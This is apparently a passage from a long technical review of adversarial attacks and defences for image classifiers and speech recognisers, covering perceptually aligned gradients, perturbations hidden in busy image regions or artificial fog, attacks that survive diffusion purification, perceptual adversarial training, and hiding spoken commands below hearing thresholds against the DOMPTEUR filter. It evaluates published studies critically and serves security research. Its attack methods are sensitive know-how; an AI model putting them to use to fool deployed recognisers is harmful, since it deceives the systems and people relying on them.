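Some of the successful perturbations looked meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues magnified the change that made the model mistake a cat for a dog, they could see something dog-like in it, and a change to a picture of the sea clearly suggested an apple. Others had no apparent meaning. The researchers did not count each kind or ask a panel of viewers to judge them, but even a few meaningless perturbations contradict the claim that only meaningful ones can fool the model.

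The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported an accuracy near zero. Fort found the mistake and described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the changes could grow to 160/255. One picture, at 83/255, was visibly covered in noise. A reader who took it for a typical successful attack would have thought the defence had forced a conspicuous change, when a programming error had caused it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

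Some disagreement remains. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues could test only the models that the released code produced, which did not include the three-model ensemble behind the 72% claim. That ensemble may be somewhat more robust, but its AutoAttack score is weak evidence of this because the ensemble relies on the same randomness and combining rule as the models they tested.

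Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count against the model, because people see the new category too. The lecture audience mentioned in the previous section saw two examples, a house that had come to look like a road and a sea that had come to look like a mountain, but two chosen pictures can't show how common this is. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, invalid images made up 28% of the model's failures. Zhang and colleagues' attacks fooled the model on about 89 of every hundred CIFAR-10 pictures. If the same share of those 89 were invalid, about 64 would still show their original object. Invalid images would have to be far more common against this defence for most of its claimed robustness to hold up.

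Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence that failed in the same way, ME-Net from 2019. It is based on matrix estimation, which reconstructs a table of numbers from incomplete or noisy entries. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in 2020 that it had little robustness on CIFAR-10 against attacks that took the defence into account.

Researchers call gradients of this kind "perceptually aligned". The title of a 2022 paper by Ganz, Kawar and Elad asks whether such gradients imply adversarial robustness, and Zhang and colleagues cite the paper when they say that the gradients need not imply it. A weaker link between the two is still possible, because the broken defence kept an accuracy of 11% to 14%, while ordinary ensembles in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests fell to about zero at the same budget. These figures are upper limits, since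 a better attack might lower them.

### Where recognisable perturbations come from

If robustness doesn't guarantee recognisable perturbations and recognisable perturbations don't guarantee robustness, something else must explain why they so often occur together. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, looked for a property of training that is enough to produce them. They started from an approximation that holds for small perturbations:

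L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss L. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the last term to at most ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, just as ε‖w‖₁ was the limit for the linear classifier in the first section's worked example. Adversarial training therefore roughly minimises

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁

The first term rewards correct answers, so it determines where the boundary between the classes lies. The second penalises steep slopes, so the model's scores change smoothly as the picture changes.

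Helland and VanHoudnos argue that the two effects together are enough to make attack images look meaningful. A suitably placed boundary makes the gradient point towards typical pictures of another class, and a smooth surface keeps an attack from getting stuck before it reaches them. This complements the account in which adversarial training stops a model from relying on faint patterns that people don't use.

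They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training the same small network in several ways. Each attack started from random noise, aimed at a chosen class and could change the image by any amount. Against the ordinary model, the images stayed mostly unrecognisable. When training penalised steep slopes directly, recognisable parts appeared, such as tyres, antlers and a ship's mast. Adversarial training gave the clearest pictures, including a deer and a truck.

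The ranking by appearance did not match the ranking by robustness, though. The most robust model used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against consistent answers on altered ones. Its attack images were less recognisable than those from two less robust forms of adversarial training. When Helland and VanHoudnos gave consistency an extreme weight, the model called every picture a ship. Nothing could change its answer, so it was perfectly robust, but attacks on it produced nothing meaningful. Conversely, defensive distillation, which earlier work had shown to be ineffective, gave more recognisable attack images than no defence.

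This evidence is all qualitative, and Helland and VanHoudnos themselves judged the pictures. But their explanation suggests how *Ensemble everything everywhere* could produce convincing images and still fail. An attack with room for large changes can follow the broad slopes that Zhang and colleagues found by averaging, and produce something like an apple. An attack confined to 8/255 is hindered by the spikes, and may miss a harmful perturbation that is close by. If so, the pear and the elephant show that the model had learned the general look of apples and dinosaurs, which is little evidence of how it handles the small changes that the benchmark tests.

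An attack image can be recognisable without reflecting how people define the category. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that attacks aimed at "horse" often produced a rider as well as a horse. About a fifth of the horses in the training pictures had riders.

### Visible attacks and smaller ones on the same model

A visible perturbation shows that one successful attack was visible, but not that every successful attack must be. Showing that would require ruling out every change that fools the model and that people would miss. Two smaller studies illustrate the difference, because each includes both an attack that produced striking pictures and another that needed much less change.

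In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) trained a classifier with the explicit goal that successful attacks on it would produce recognisable digits. While the classifier learned to read MNIST digits, a second network, the critic, learned to tell attack images from genuine digits of the class the attack was aiming for. Training rewarded the classifier when attacks on it produced images that fooled the critic. If an attack altered a 1 so that the classifier read it as a 7, the altered image was supposed to pass for a real 7.

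Unlike Fort and Lakshminarayanan, they then checked the result with people. They attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits and divided the altered pictures among 400 online workers, who each labelled 25. The table gives the results for a convolutional network under five kinds of training. It also gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation, as a fraction of the picture's ℓ2 size, for the attack whose images the workers saw and for a well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for small changes.

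| Training | Workers chose the attack's target | Workers chose the original digit | Size, attack shown to workers | Size, Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5% | 96.5% | 0.207 | 0.148 |
| One-step adversarial training | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.286 | 0.191 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 26.8% | 67.7% | 0.330 | 0.195 |
| Margin maximisation | 81.8% | 13.2% | 0.470 | 0.225 |
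| Adversary critic | 92.3% | 6.5% | 0.590 | 0.278 |

(Virtual adversarial training rewards a model for giving the same answer before and after a perturbation, without using the correct label. Margin maximisation tries to keep the boundary between classes far from the training pictures.)

The workers' judgements are much better evidence than a few sample images. With the critic, more than nine in ten attack images were category-changing, but only one worker judged each image, so we can't tell how often people would have disagreed. A fully connected network, which is a simpler type, gave a similar figure, 88%.

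But the perturbations also grew steadily larger down the table. Those made against the critic-trained model were nearly three times as large as those made against the ordinary one, so their size may explain part of the effect. Gaziv and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing perturbations of equal size.

The attack shown to the workers also changed each digit more than it needed to, continuing until the model was as confident in the wrong answer as it had been in the right one. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the same critic-trained model with less than half the change on average. Matyasko and Chau describe pictures near the point where the answer flips as visually confusing, but the workers did not label those. Perturbations about as large as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, at 0.286, changed the digit for only 19% of pictures when the target was the adversarially trained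 model. The two sets of perturbations may have taken different forms, so this only hints that the 92% would have been lower for the smaller attack.

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, tried to make a network depend more on shape and less on texture. They permanently switched off randomly chosen units in its early layers, as many as 90% in some versions, so that fine texture could not pass through intact. The altered network does seem to have relied more on shape. When they cut pictures into patches and shuffled them, which destroys an object's shape but keeps its texture, it made more mistakes than an ordinary network.

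Luo and colleagues also found that attacks on their networks changed the shapes of objects, and suggested that the resulting images "may even fool humans". Their examples use budgets of 16/255 and 32/255, two and four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

Another of their tests used an attack that relies only on the model's answers. It starts from a picture altered so heavily that the model gets it wrong, then reduces the change for as long as the answer stays wrong. Against the altered network, the mean squared change per value had a median of 0.000035, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its square root is about 0.006, or 1.5 levels out of 255, compared with 0.7 levels for an ordinary network, so the defence roughly doubled the change this attack needed. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 1.5 levels would still be well below the four levels at which viewers first noticed an attack on Sen and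 colleagues' panda.

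## Image attacks that take another form instead of becoming obvious

A defence that forces attackers to make larger changes to an image often makes those changes easier to notice. But viewers can miss a large change in a cluttered part of the image, or mistake it for something natural such as fog. An attacker who knows the defence can sometimes get past it without making a larger change.

### Hiding changes in busy parts of a picture

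Some defences push attackers towards larger perturbations that leave visible artefacts, as Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*. The artefacts are easiest to see in uniform areas, and people learn to recognise them after looking at several examples. The researchers therefore tried to put the changes where people would struggle to see them.

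An attack that normally moves every pixel by the same amount in each of many small steps also worked when the changes were uneven. With a map that reduced the changes to 43% of their full strength on average, the attack made a network classify an image as "slug" with more than 99% confidence after 14 steps. At 14% it took 17 steps, and at 4% it took 86. An attacker could therefore choose where to put the changes, although the affected pixels then had to change more.

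To choose the places, Göpfert and colleagues measured how varied the picture is around each pixel, using the entropy of the neighbourhood:

S = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of nearby pixels with a particular grey value, and the sum runs over all the values that occur. The entropy is 0 if every pixel has the same value, and log 16, or 4 with base-2 logarithms, if 16 values occur equally often. The attack changed only high-entropy areas, which in a typical photograph might be foliage or gravel.

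Thirty-five people then compared pairs of pictures made from 80 photographs. Each pair showed an original beside an identical copy or a version altered by either the ordinary attack or the entropy-guided attack. The pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and people answered "Identical" or "Different" in their own time. They almost always recognised identical pairs. On average, they answered "Identical" more than half the time for the entropy-guided attack but less than half the time for the ordinary one, so the entropy-guided changes were harder to notice even beside the original.

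In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, participants chose "Identical" significantly less often for the hidden attack than for pairs that really were identical, so people must have detected the change in some pictures. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that people did not see the hidden changes as differences.

The study also attacked an ordinary Inception V3 with no defence. The perturbations were large because the attack had to make the model 99% certain of a chosen wrong answer and had no effective size limit, which is only a stand-in for what a defence would require. Göpfert and colleagues left open how well defences would work against such attacks. Adversarial training might make the changes harder to hide, since it tends to concentrate a model's sensitivity on features that people also use. If a robust model recognises a bird by its outline, changes to the gravel behind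 it may have little effect. But feathers, fur and edges are busy areas too, so an attacker might be able to hide changes on the object itself.

### Visible changes that look natural

Viewers can also see a perturbation clearly without realising that anyone added it. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, added artificial fog to aerial photographs that classifiers sort into categories such as "golf course" and "river". They built the fog from smooth random patterns at six scales, a common way of drawing clouds in computer graphics, then adjusted it using the classifier's gradient. They did not limit the perturbation's size in any norm.

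Fog this thick is obvious to anyone. Under the published settings, the final image is 60% fog and 40% original, which reduces the original's contrast to 40% of what it was. A black pixel brightens by at least 31 grey levels and possibly by as many as 153, whereas the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8. The adjustments aimed at the classifier are much smaller, changing a pixel by at most about ten levels compared with the same fog left unadjusted.

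That small part caused most of the errors. In unadjusted fog of this density, most classifiers kept over 90% of their normal accuracy. The adjusted fog fooled eight classifiers on an average of 96.8% of the pictures in one collection and 99.96% in another. The fog therefore seems to partly hide a perturbation not much larger than the usual budget, though it probably also makes that perturbation more effective by washing out the picture.

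Zhuang and colleagues then passed the altered pictures through two input transformations, JPEG compression and total-variation smoothing. The smoothing discards half of the pixels at random, then rebuilds the picture to fit the remaining pixels with as little variation between neighbours as possible. The table compares the success rates they highlight, for one classifier under each defence, with the rates without a defence.

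| Attack | ResNet50, no defence | ResNet50, JPEG | DenseNet121, no defence | DenseNet121, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 96.6% | 30.1% | 96.5% | 68.3% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 28.1% | 100% | 22.8% |
| Many-step noise attack | 100% | 21.6% | 100% | 23.8% |

Fog had only a slight advantage over noise under JPEG compression, which still stopped about two-thirds of the fog attacks. Under smoothing, fog succeeded about three times as often as noise, probably because smoothing removes fine grain, while fog varies slowly across the picture.

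The smoothing result lacks a comparison with images whose fog had not been adjusted. A classifier may fail on a washed-out picture rebuilt from half of its pixels even without that adjustment, so the defence itself could have caused some of the 68.3%. The attacks also did not account for the transformations, and noise designed to survive smoothing might have done better.

Zhuang and colleagues describe the foggy pictures as visually natural based on examples, but they report no ratings by viewers. Whether fog arouses suspicion also depends on what the viewer knows. Someone with a single aerial photograph may see the fog and take it for weather, but an analyst who also has a clear picture of the same place taken at the same time would have reason to suspect that the fog was added.

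*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) provides some evidence that people accept large changes about as readily as small ones when the changes have a suitable style. Its attack gives changes a natural style and doesn't limit their size. In the study, 130 people recruited online saw altered pictures one at a time and said whether each looked "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% of the camouflaged pictures, 77.3% of pictures with small noise-like perturbations and 19.0% of pictures with adversarial patches, which concentrate the change in one visible area. The gap between camouflage and noise is small enough to be due to chance. The test used only altered pictures, so it doesn't show how many real photographs the same people would have rejected.

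Other studies suggest that attackers can't assume their images will look natural. In SCOOTER, viewers looking for signs of editing rated images from all six colour and diffusion attacks as clearly more modified than real photographs. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 published attacks on six image collections, gathered more than 30,000 judgements, and found that most of the attacks made changes people could see. Half of the attacks planted a hidden trigger in the model beforehand. Some participants compared altered pictures with the originals, while others, both novices and people who knew about such attacks, had to pick out altered pictures without seeing the originals.

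The measurements by Liu and colleagues also show that image-similarity metrics capture a change of form poorly. One of their attacks filters out fine grain and leaves a smooth perturbation. By mean squared error, it altered the pictures nearly twice as much as a many-step noise attack at 8/255 (65 against 35). But by LPIPS and ordinary SSIM, its pictures were closer to the originals than the noise attack's were. They were further away by a version of SSIM that compares pictures at several scales.

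### Perturbations that survive purification

Diffusion purifiers seem well suited to removing noise-like perturbations, because they bury the whole picture in noise before rebuilding it. The purifier first mixes the input x with random noise z:

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here *a* starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the purifier adds more noise. An image generator then removes the noise step by step. The perturbation remains if the purifier adds too little noise, but with too much, the generator cannot recover what the picture showed and may produce something else.

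*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests DiffPure, one of the best-known purifiers, with 150 steps of added noise. On the schedule diffusion models commonly use, the noise added to each pixel value has a standard deviation of roughly 60 grey levels. A perturbation of only four levels would seem too small to survive this.

However, the noise can hide the change to each pixel without hiding the pattern those changes form. If an attacker moves each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture by four levels in a coordinated pattern, the pattern has an ℓ2 size of about 1,550 levels. Because the noise is random, it mostly cancels out along any one pattern, and it typically strengthens or weakens this one by only about 60 levels. The generator may therefore rebuild a picture that still contains the pattern.

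To find patterns that survive, an attacker has to account for the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* did this with a fast stand-in purifier, averaging over its random choices, and then tested the resulting perturbations unchanged on eight other purifiers, each protecting the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The table compares the success rates with those of a noise attack that ignored purification. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

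| Purifier | Attack that ignores purification | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense (diffusion) | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Added noise and blurring | 32.8% | 96.2% |
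| None | 100% | 87.6% |

Across the five diffusion purifiers, the attack's average success rate rose from about 10% to 73%. (The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the simpler purifiers and the unprotected classifier.) The attacker achieved this by changing the pattern within the same perturbation budget. The new pattern was less effective than ordinary noise against the unprotected classifier, and it worked slightly better with SSNI in place than with no purifier.

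The choice of stand-in mattered, since perturbations made through a simple averaging filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. An attacker who adapts to the wrong kind of purifier may therefore gain almost nothing. All of these tests used a classifier without adversarial training, so they don't show how well purification and adversarial training would work together.

Nobody tested these pictures on viewers, but changes of this size seem close to the limit of what people can see. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) found that people called 11% of pairs different after an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, compared with 4% of identical pairs. The DiffPure defence also makes visible changes of its own, which may be more noticeable than the attack's.

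### Training against changes that people can't see

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a defence that covers imperceptible changes of every form, including forms that the defender hasn't thought of. Adversarial training normally uses a norm to define the set S of permitted perturbations. They used LPIPS, the learned perceptual metric, instead:

S = all δ for which d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

Here d is the LPIPS distance between the two pictures, computed without the weights fitted to human choices. The rest of the min-max problem stays the same. This method is called perceptual adversarial training.

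Equally visible changes can differ greatly in size when measured by norms, so an ℓ2 budget that covered slight distortions and recolourings as well as noise would have to be enormous, and the model would perform poorly. LPIPS gave these kinds of change much more similar distances, so one moderate budget could cover them all.

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 picture pairs from online workers to check that LPIPS follows human perception. The workers saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same or different. The altered pictures came from seven attacks at three strengths, and each attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it.

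The study therefore measured how noticeable attacks on defended models are. The table gives the results at medium strength. The classifiers sort photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. The last two attacks target perceptually trained models and use LPIPS budgets.

| Attack | Pairs called different | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 11% | 81.7% | 55.7% |
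| ℓ2 noise | 12% | 75.3% | 41.0% |
| Changes to JPEG's frequency components | 16% | 84.8% | 74.8% |
| Small local distortions | 17% | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 90.1% | 69.3% |
| PPGD (LPIPS budget) | 9% | 75.7% | 31.1% |
| LPA (LPIPS budget) | 27% | 75.7% | 1.6% |

The ℓ2 row is evidence against the claim that defended models fall only to obvious changes. The attack cut accuracy from 75% to 41% on a model trained against ℓ2 attacks, yet people called only 12% of the pairs different. When the budget doubled to about 9.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they called 51% different. Gaziv and colleagues used a budget of 30, more than three times as large, so most viewers could probably have told their altered pictures from the originals.

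When LPIPS distance was computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, an attack's average distance correlated closely with how often people called its pictures different from the originals (r = 0.94). But this correlation compares averages across attacks, so LPIPS can still be far off for particular kinds of change. PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS budget, yet people noticed LPA's changes three times as often.

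Perceptual training also made the model more robust to attacks it was not trained on. The table compares the accuracy of three models. "All five" is the share of pictures that a model classified correctly under every one of the first five attacks.

| Attack | Trained on ℓ∞ noise | Trained on ℓ2 noise | Perceptually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| ℓ2 noise | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
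| JPEG components | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Local distortions | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The gains were against distortions and recolouring, which norms handle badly. Against noise, the perceptually trained model did slightly worse than the one trained on ℓ2 noise. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained model withstood four unfamiliar attacks on 27.8% of pictures, compared with 21.4% for the best model trained directly on all four. This broader protection involved a trade-off. The perceptually trained model's accuracy was only 71.6% on unaltered pictures, and under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 it scored 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained on such attacks.

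LPA exposes the main weakness of perceptually trained models. It uses the gradients of both the classifier and the LPIPS metric to search for a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss, with a penalty whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds the budget. At medium strength, it defeated these models almost completely. Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting pictures imperceptible, although people called 27% of the pairs different. If the pictures in the human study were typical, the attack fooled the model and the viewer saw no difference in about seven in ten judgements. At the smallest LPIPS budget, LPA still succeeded 76.5% of the time, and people called 14% of its pairs different.

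Part of the problem may be that LPIPS distances depend on which image classifier supplies the internal responses, and any classifier can be used. The model in the last column of the table was trained with distances based on its own responses. When LPA used those distances, the model's accuracy was 40% to 54%, depending on how the attack brought pictures back within the budget. When LPA used AlexNet's distances, with a budget adjusted to be comparable, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. But this mismatch can't fully explain the problem, because a model trained with AlexNet's distances did no better. Training used a faster, simpler version of LPA, which may have missed perturbations that the full attack finds.

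Later work also casts doubt on whether any current metric can define the right neighbourhood. Liu and colleagues compared 24 metrics, including LPIPS, with people's answers. They found that some could help design attacks, but that a significant gap remained between measured image quality and what viewers noticed.

A model that withstood every imperceptible change would still be vulnerable to visible ones. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately excluded changes that people can see but that don't alter the object, such as patches, and thick fog would fall outside their budget for the same reason. A defender could widen the LPIPS budget to cover such fog, but the wider budget would probably also cover pictures in which the object had changed, which would bring back the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues described for norms.

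## Speech recognition restricted to what people can hear

Laidlaw and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand changes that a perceptual metric rates as small. Another option is to remove whatever people can't perceive before the input reaches the model, so that an attacker gains nothing by altering it. This is easier with sound than with pictures, because engineers have long removed inaudible parts of recordings to make files smaller. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a speech recogniser this way. They accepted that some attacks would still succeed and tried to make those attacks audible.

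### Hearing thresholds and masking

The level at which a tone becomes audible is its hearing threshold, which depends on the tone's pitch. Very low and very high tones need much more energy to be heard than those in between.

Masking raises the threshold of hearing. A tone of 1,000 hertz (Hz) at 60 dB, for example, hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. A loud sound also hides quieter ones that follow it, because hearing can take a few hundred milliseconds to recover. Because the auditory system needs time to process sound, a loud sound also masks sounds just before it, but much more weakly.

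MP3 encoders use these effects to save space. They divide a recording into short time segments and frequency bands, estimate the threshold for each from listening experiments, and discard detail below it. The estimates describe an average listener, so some people may still hear a sound just under the threshold.

### Hiding a command below the threshold

Attackers used hearing thresholds before defenders did. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Kaldi, a widely used open-source speech recogniser. Kaldi uses a neural network to estimate the speech sounds in each moment of a recording, then searches for the most likely sequence of words. The attack follows the gradient towards a chosen sentence but scales down any change that would exceed the hearing threshold. A setting, λ,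 lets the changes exceed the threshold by a given number of decibels.

Keeping the changes quiet made the attack harder. The researchers measured this with the word error rate, which here is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript, compared with the attacker's sentence, divided by the number of words in that sentence. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. After 500 steps on speech recordings, the error rate was 2% without the threshold, 36% at λ = 20 dB and 138% at λ = 0. With up to 5,000 steps, the attack produced the exact sentence in 98 of 100 trials on speech at λ = 40 dB and in 91 of 100 on music at λ = 0.

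Even at λ = 0, some of the changes exceeded the threshold, because altering one frequency also affects its neighbours. By the researchers' own measure, the changes to speech exceeded it by about 3 dB on average, compared with 10 dB when the attack ignored the threshold.

In a soundproof chamber, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered recordings over headphones. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the altered versions. Nobody wrote down the hidden sentence, and nobody recognised any speech when the perturbation played alone. Lepori and Firestone's experiments show that transcription can underestimate what listeners hear, but these listeners could replay each recording as often as they liked.

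Thirty listeners also took a MUSHRA test, in which people compare several versions of a recording with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original, called the hidden reference, and a deliberately poor version, called the anchor. Schönherr and colleagues excluded anyone who too often rated the hidden reference below 90 or the anchor above 90, which removed three people.

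Listeners rated the anchor, the attack that ignored hearing thresholds, clearly worse than the hidden attacks. But they usually rated the original above the hidden attacks too, so they could hear the difference in most of the recordings. In one recording of birdsong, many listeners rated the altered versions about as highly as the original. Schönherr and colleagues point out that a victim would normally have no original to compare with, so these ratings don't show that they would notice the changes.

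The researchers also passed some altered recordings through MP3 compression, after which Kaldi recovered neither the original sentence nor the attacker's. They predicted that training a recogniser on MP3-encoded speech would move its weakness into the range people can hear rather than remove it. Three of them later worked on DOMPTEUR, a defence based on that prediction.

### Deleting what people can't hear

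DOMPTEUR is a modified version of Kaldi. It measures the strength S(n, k) of the incoming sound at each moment n and frequency k, and estimates the hearing threshold H(n, k) from the same sound. It then applies a simple rule:

keep S(n, k) if S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ; otherwise set it to zero

The margin Φ, in decibels, controls how much the filter deletes. At Φ = 0, it deletes only sounds below the hearing model's threshold of audibility. At Φ = 12, it also deletes audible sounds up to 12 dB above that threshold.

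A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7000 Hz. Kaldi's recordings contain frequencies up to 8000 Hz, but the human voice mostly lies between about 300 and 5000 Hz. Finally, Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the recogniser from scratch on filtered speech. The defence combines an input transformation with a model that has learned to work without the parts of the signal that the filters remove.

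However, the filter can miss inaudible perturbations because it tests the strength of the altered sound as a whole, not of the perturbation by itself. Suppose part of a vowel has a strength of 60 dB where the threshold is 40 dB. Adding a 35 dB perturbation at that frequency raises the total to at most about 60.5 dB. The perturbation is inaudible according to the hearing model, but the total is far enough above the threshold to pass through the filter even at Φ = 14. The defence stops attackers from adding inaudible sounds to near-silence, but it can't rule out small changes to sounds that are already loud.

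### The cost in recognition errors

Eisenhofer and colleagues measured how the restriction affects accuracy, using recordings of people reading 333 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, about 42 minutes of speech. The table gives the word error rate on unaltered recordings.

| Threshold filter | All frequencies | 200–7000 Hz only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.90% | 5.55% |
| Φ = 0 | 6.50% | 6.10% |
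| Φ = 14 | 8.05% | 7.83% |

At Φ = 0 with the narrower band, the recogniser's word error rate barely rises. At Φ = 14, the recogniser makes an error about once in 13 words instead of once in 17. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker who knows the system fully, which they report raises the word error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points.

The narrower band appeared to improve recognition by 0.35 points, or roughly 20 words in the whole test, but that may be luck. The researchers trained three models for each setting, reported the best one, and chose the band by comparing many such results. The sentences also came from clean recordings of people reading, so the test doesn't show how much the filter would reduce accuracy in a noisy kitchen, where some of the speech would be close to the threshold.

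Retraining recovers most of the accuracy lost to filtering. When the ordinary recogniser received filtered speech, its error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, which Eisenhofer and colleagues take as a sign that it had relied on sounds people can't hear. But a model retrained on the same filtered speech, with all frequencies, had an error rate of only 6.50%. Most of the increase therefore came from the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with filtered sound, and the deleted parts contained little that a recogniser needs.

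### An attack designed for the filter

Eisenhofer and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the recogniser and its filters. They set no perturbation budget, since a real attacker could always replace the recording with a spoken command. The adaptive attack followed the gradient through both filters and tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as the same four-word sentence. Only an exact match counted as success. The researchers ran the attack with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording.

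They measured the perturbations with segmental SNR, which is the average of the SNRs of the recording's 16-millisecond segments. A pause therefore counts as much as a loud vowel of the same length, though the measure still ignores frequency. Negative values mean the perturbation is louder than the speech in a typical segment.

| System | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR of successes | Quietest success |
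|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, attack without hiding | 50 | 5.80 dB | 14.44 dB |
| Undefended, attack with hiding | 37 | 8.71 dB | 18.50 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB | 10.63 dB |
| Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.85 dB | 8.31 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB | 5.53 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB | 3.23 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB | −13.56 dB |
| Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.71 dB | −11.73 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 0 | – | – |

The defence made successful attacks louder. The best evidence is the three rows where an attack without hiding succeeded on all 50 recordings, because their averages cover the same speech. The perturbations had about 1.75 times the energy at Φ = 0 that they had against the undefended recogniser, and about three times at Φ = 3. Removing only the inaudible parts of the sound stopped none of the attacks and increased the noise modestly.

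At larger margins, the attack failed on more recordings and the successful attacks were much noisier. But an attacker who can pick the recording can choose one that needs less noise. At Φ = 6, the least noisy success had an SNR of 5.53 dB, close to the average for an attack on the undefended system that didn't try to hide the noise.

The adaptive attack may also have been louder than necessary. As Eisenhofer and colleagues describe it, the attack accounted for the filters but had no step to keep its changes close to the hearing threshold. They also tried the original hidden attack on DOMPTEUR, and it never succeeded, but it was not designed for the filter. An attack that combined the two methods could look for small changes to loud sounds, which the filter lets through.

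Narrowing the frequency band on its own made the attack put more of its perturbation into the remaining frequencies, but had little effect on the perturbation's overall size. In a smaller test with 20 recordings and no threshold filter, the average SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB for six different bands. The attack failed more often when the recogniser used nothing above 3000 Hz, succeeding on 11 or 12 of the 20 recordings.

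In 400 further attacks at Φ = 0, perturbations generally grew louder as the attacker tried to fit more of the hidden sentence's speech sounds into each second, up to about 12 per second. The main experiment used about five per second, a rate chosen to make the attacker's task easy.

### Two recordings behind the headline figure

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that their defence forced attackers to add an average of 24.33 dB of noise. This is the difference between the hidden attack on the undefended recogniser and the adaptive attack at Φ = 12:

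8.71 − (−15.62) = 24.33 dB

An increase of that size means about 270 times as much energy. However, the first number is an average over 37 recordings and the second over only two, with SNRs of −13.56 and −17.69 dB. With so few successes, a single recording can move the average by several decibels. This probably explains why the average perturbation was quieter at Φ = 13 than at Φ = 12, even though the stricter filter should have made the attack harder.

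The two averages also cover different recordings. Dropping the failures could make the increase look too small, since the other 48 recordings might have needed even more noise, or too large, if the two successes were unusually noisy. Comparing only recordings that the attack altered successfully on both systems would avoid this problem, but at Φ = 12 there could be at most two.

The failures are hard to interpret. One check from Athalye and colleagues is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. This attack had no limit, and a solution always existed, because the attacker could turn the recording into the spoken command. Even at Φ = 14, the recogniser made only about eight errors per hundred words of ordinary speech, so it would usually have understood the command. The attack still failed on all 50 recordings. Its search must have got stuck, and it may also have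 missed quieter perturbations.

The filter could explain why the attack gets stuck. When a sound is too quiet to pass, the recogniser receives a zero, and the gradient for that sound is zero too. The attacker therefore can't tell from the gradient that making the sound a few decibels louder would let it through. A larger Φ creates more of these regions of zero gradient. The attack's two successes at Φ = 12 both came from the larger step sizes, as one would expect if small steps couldn't get out of these regions.

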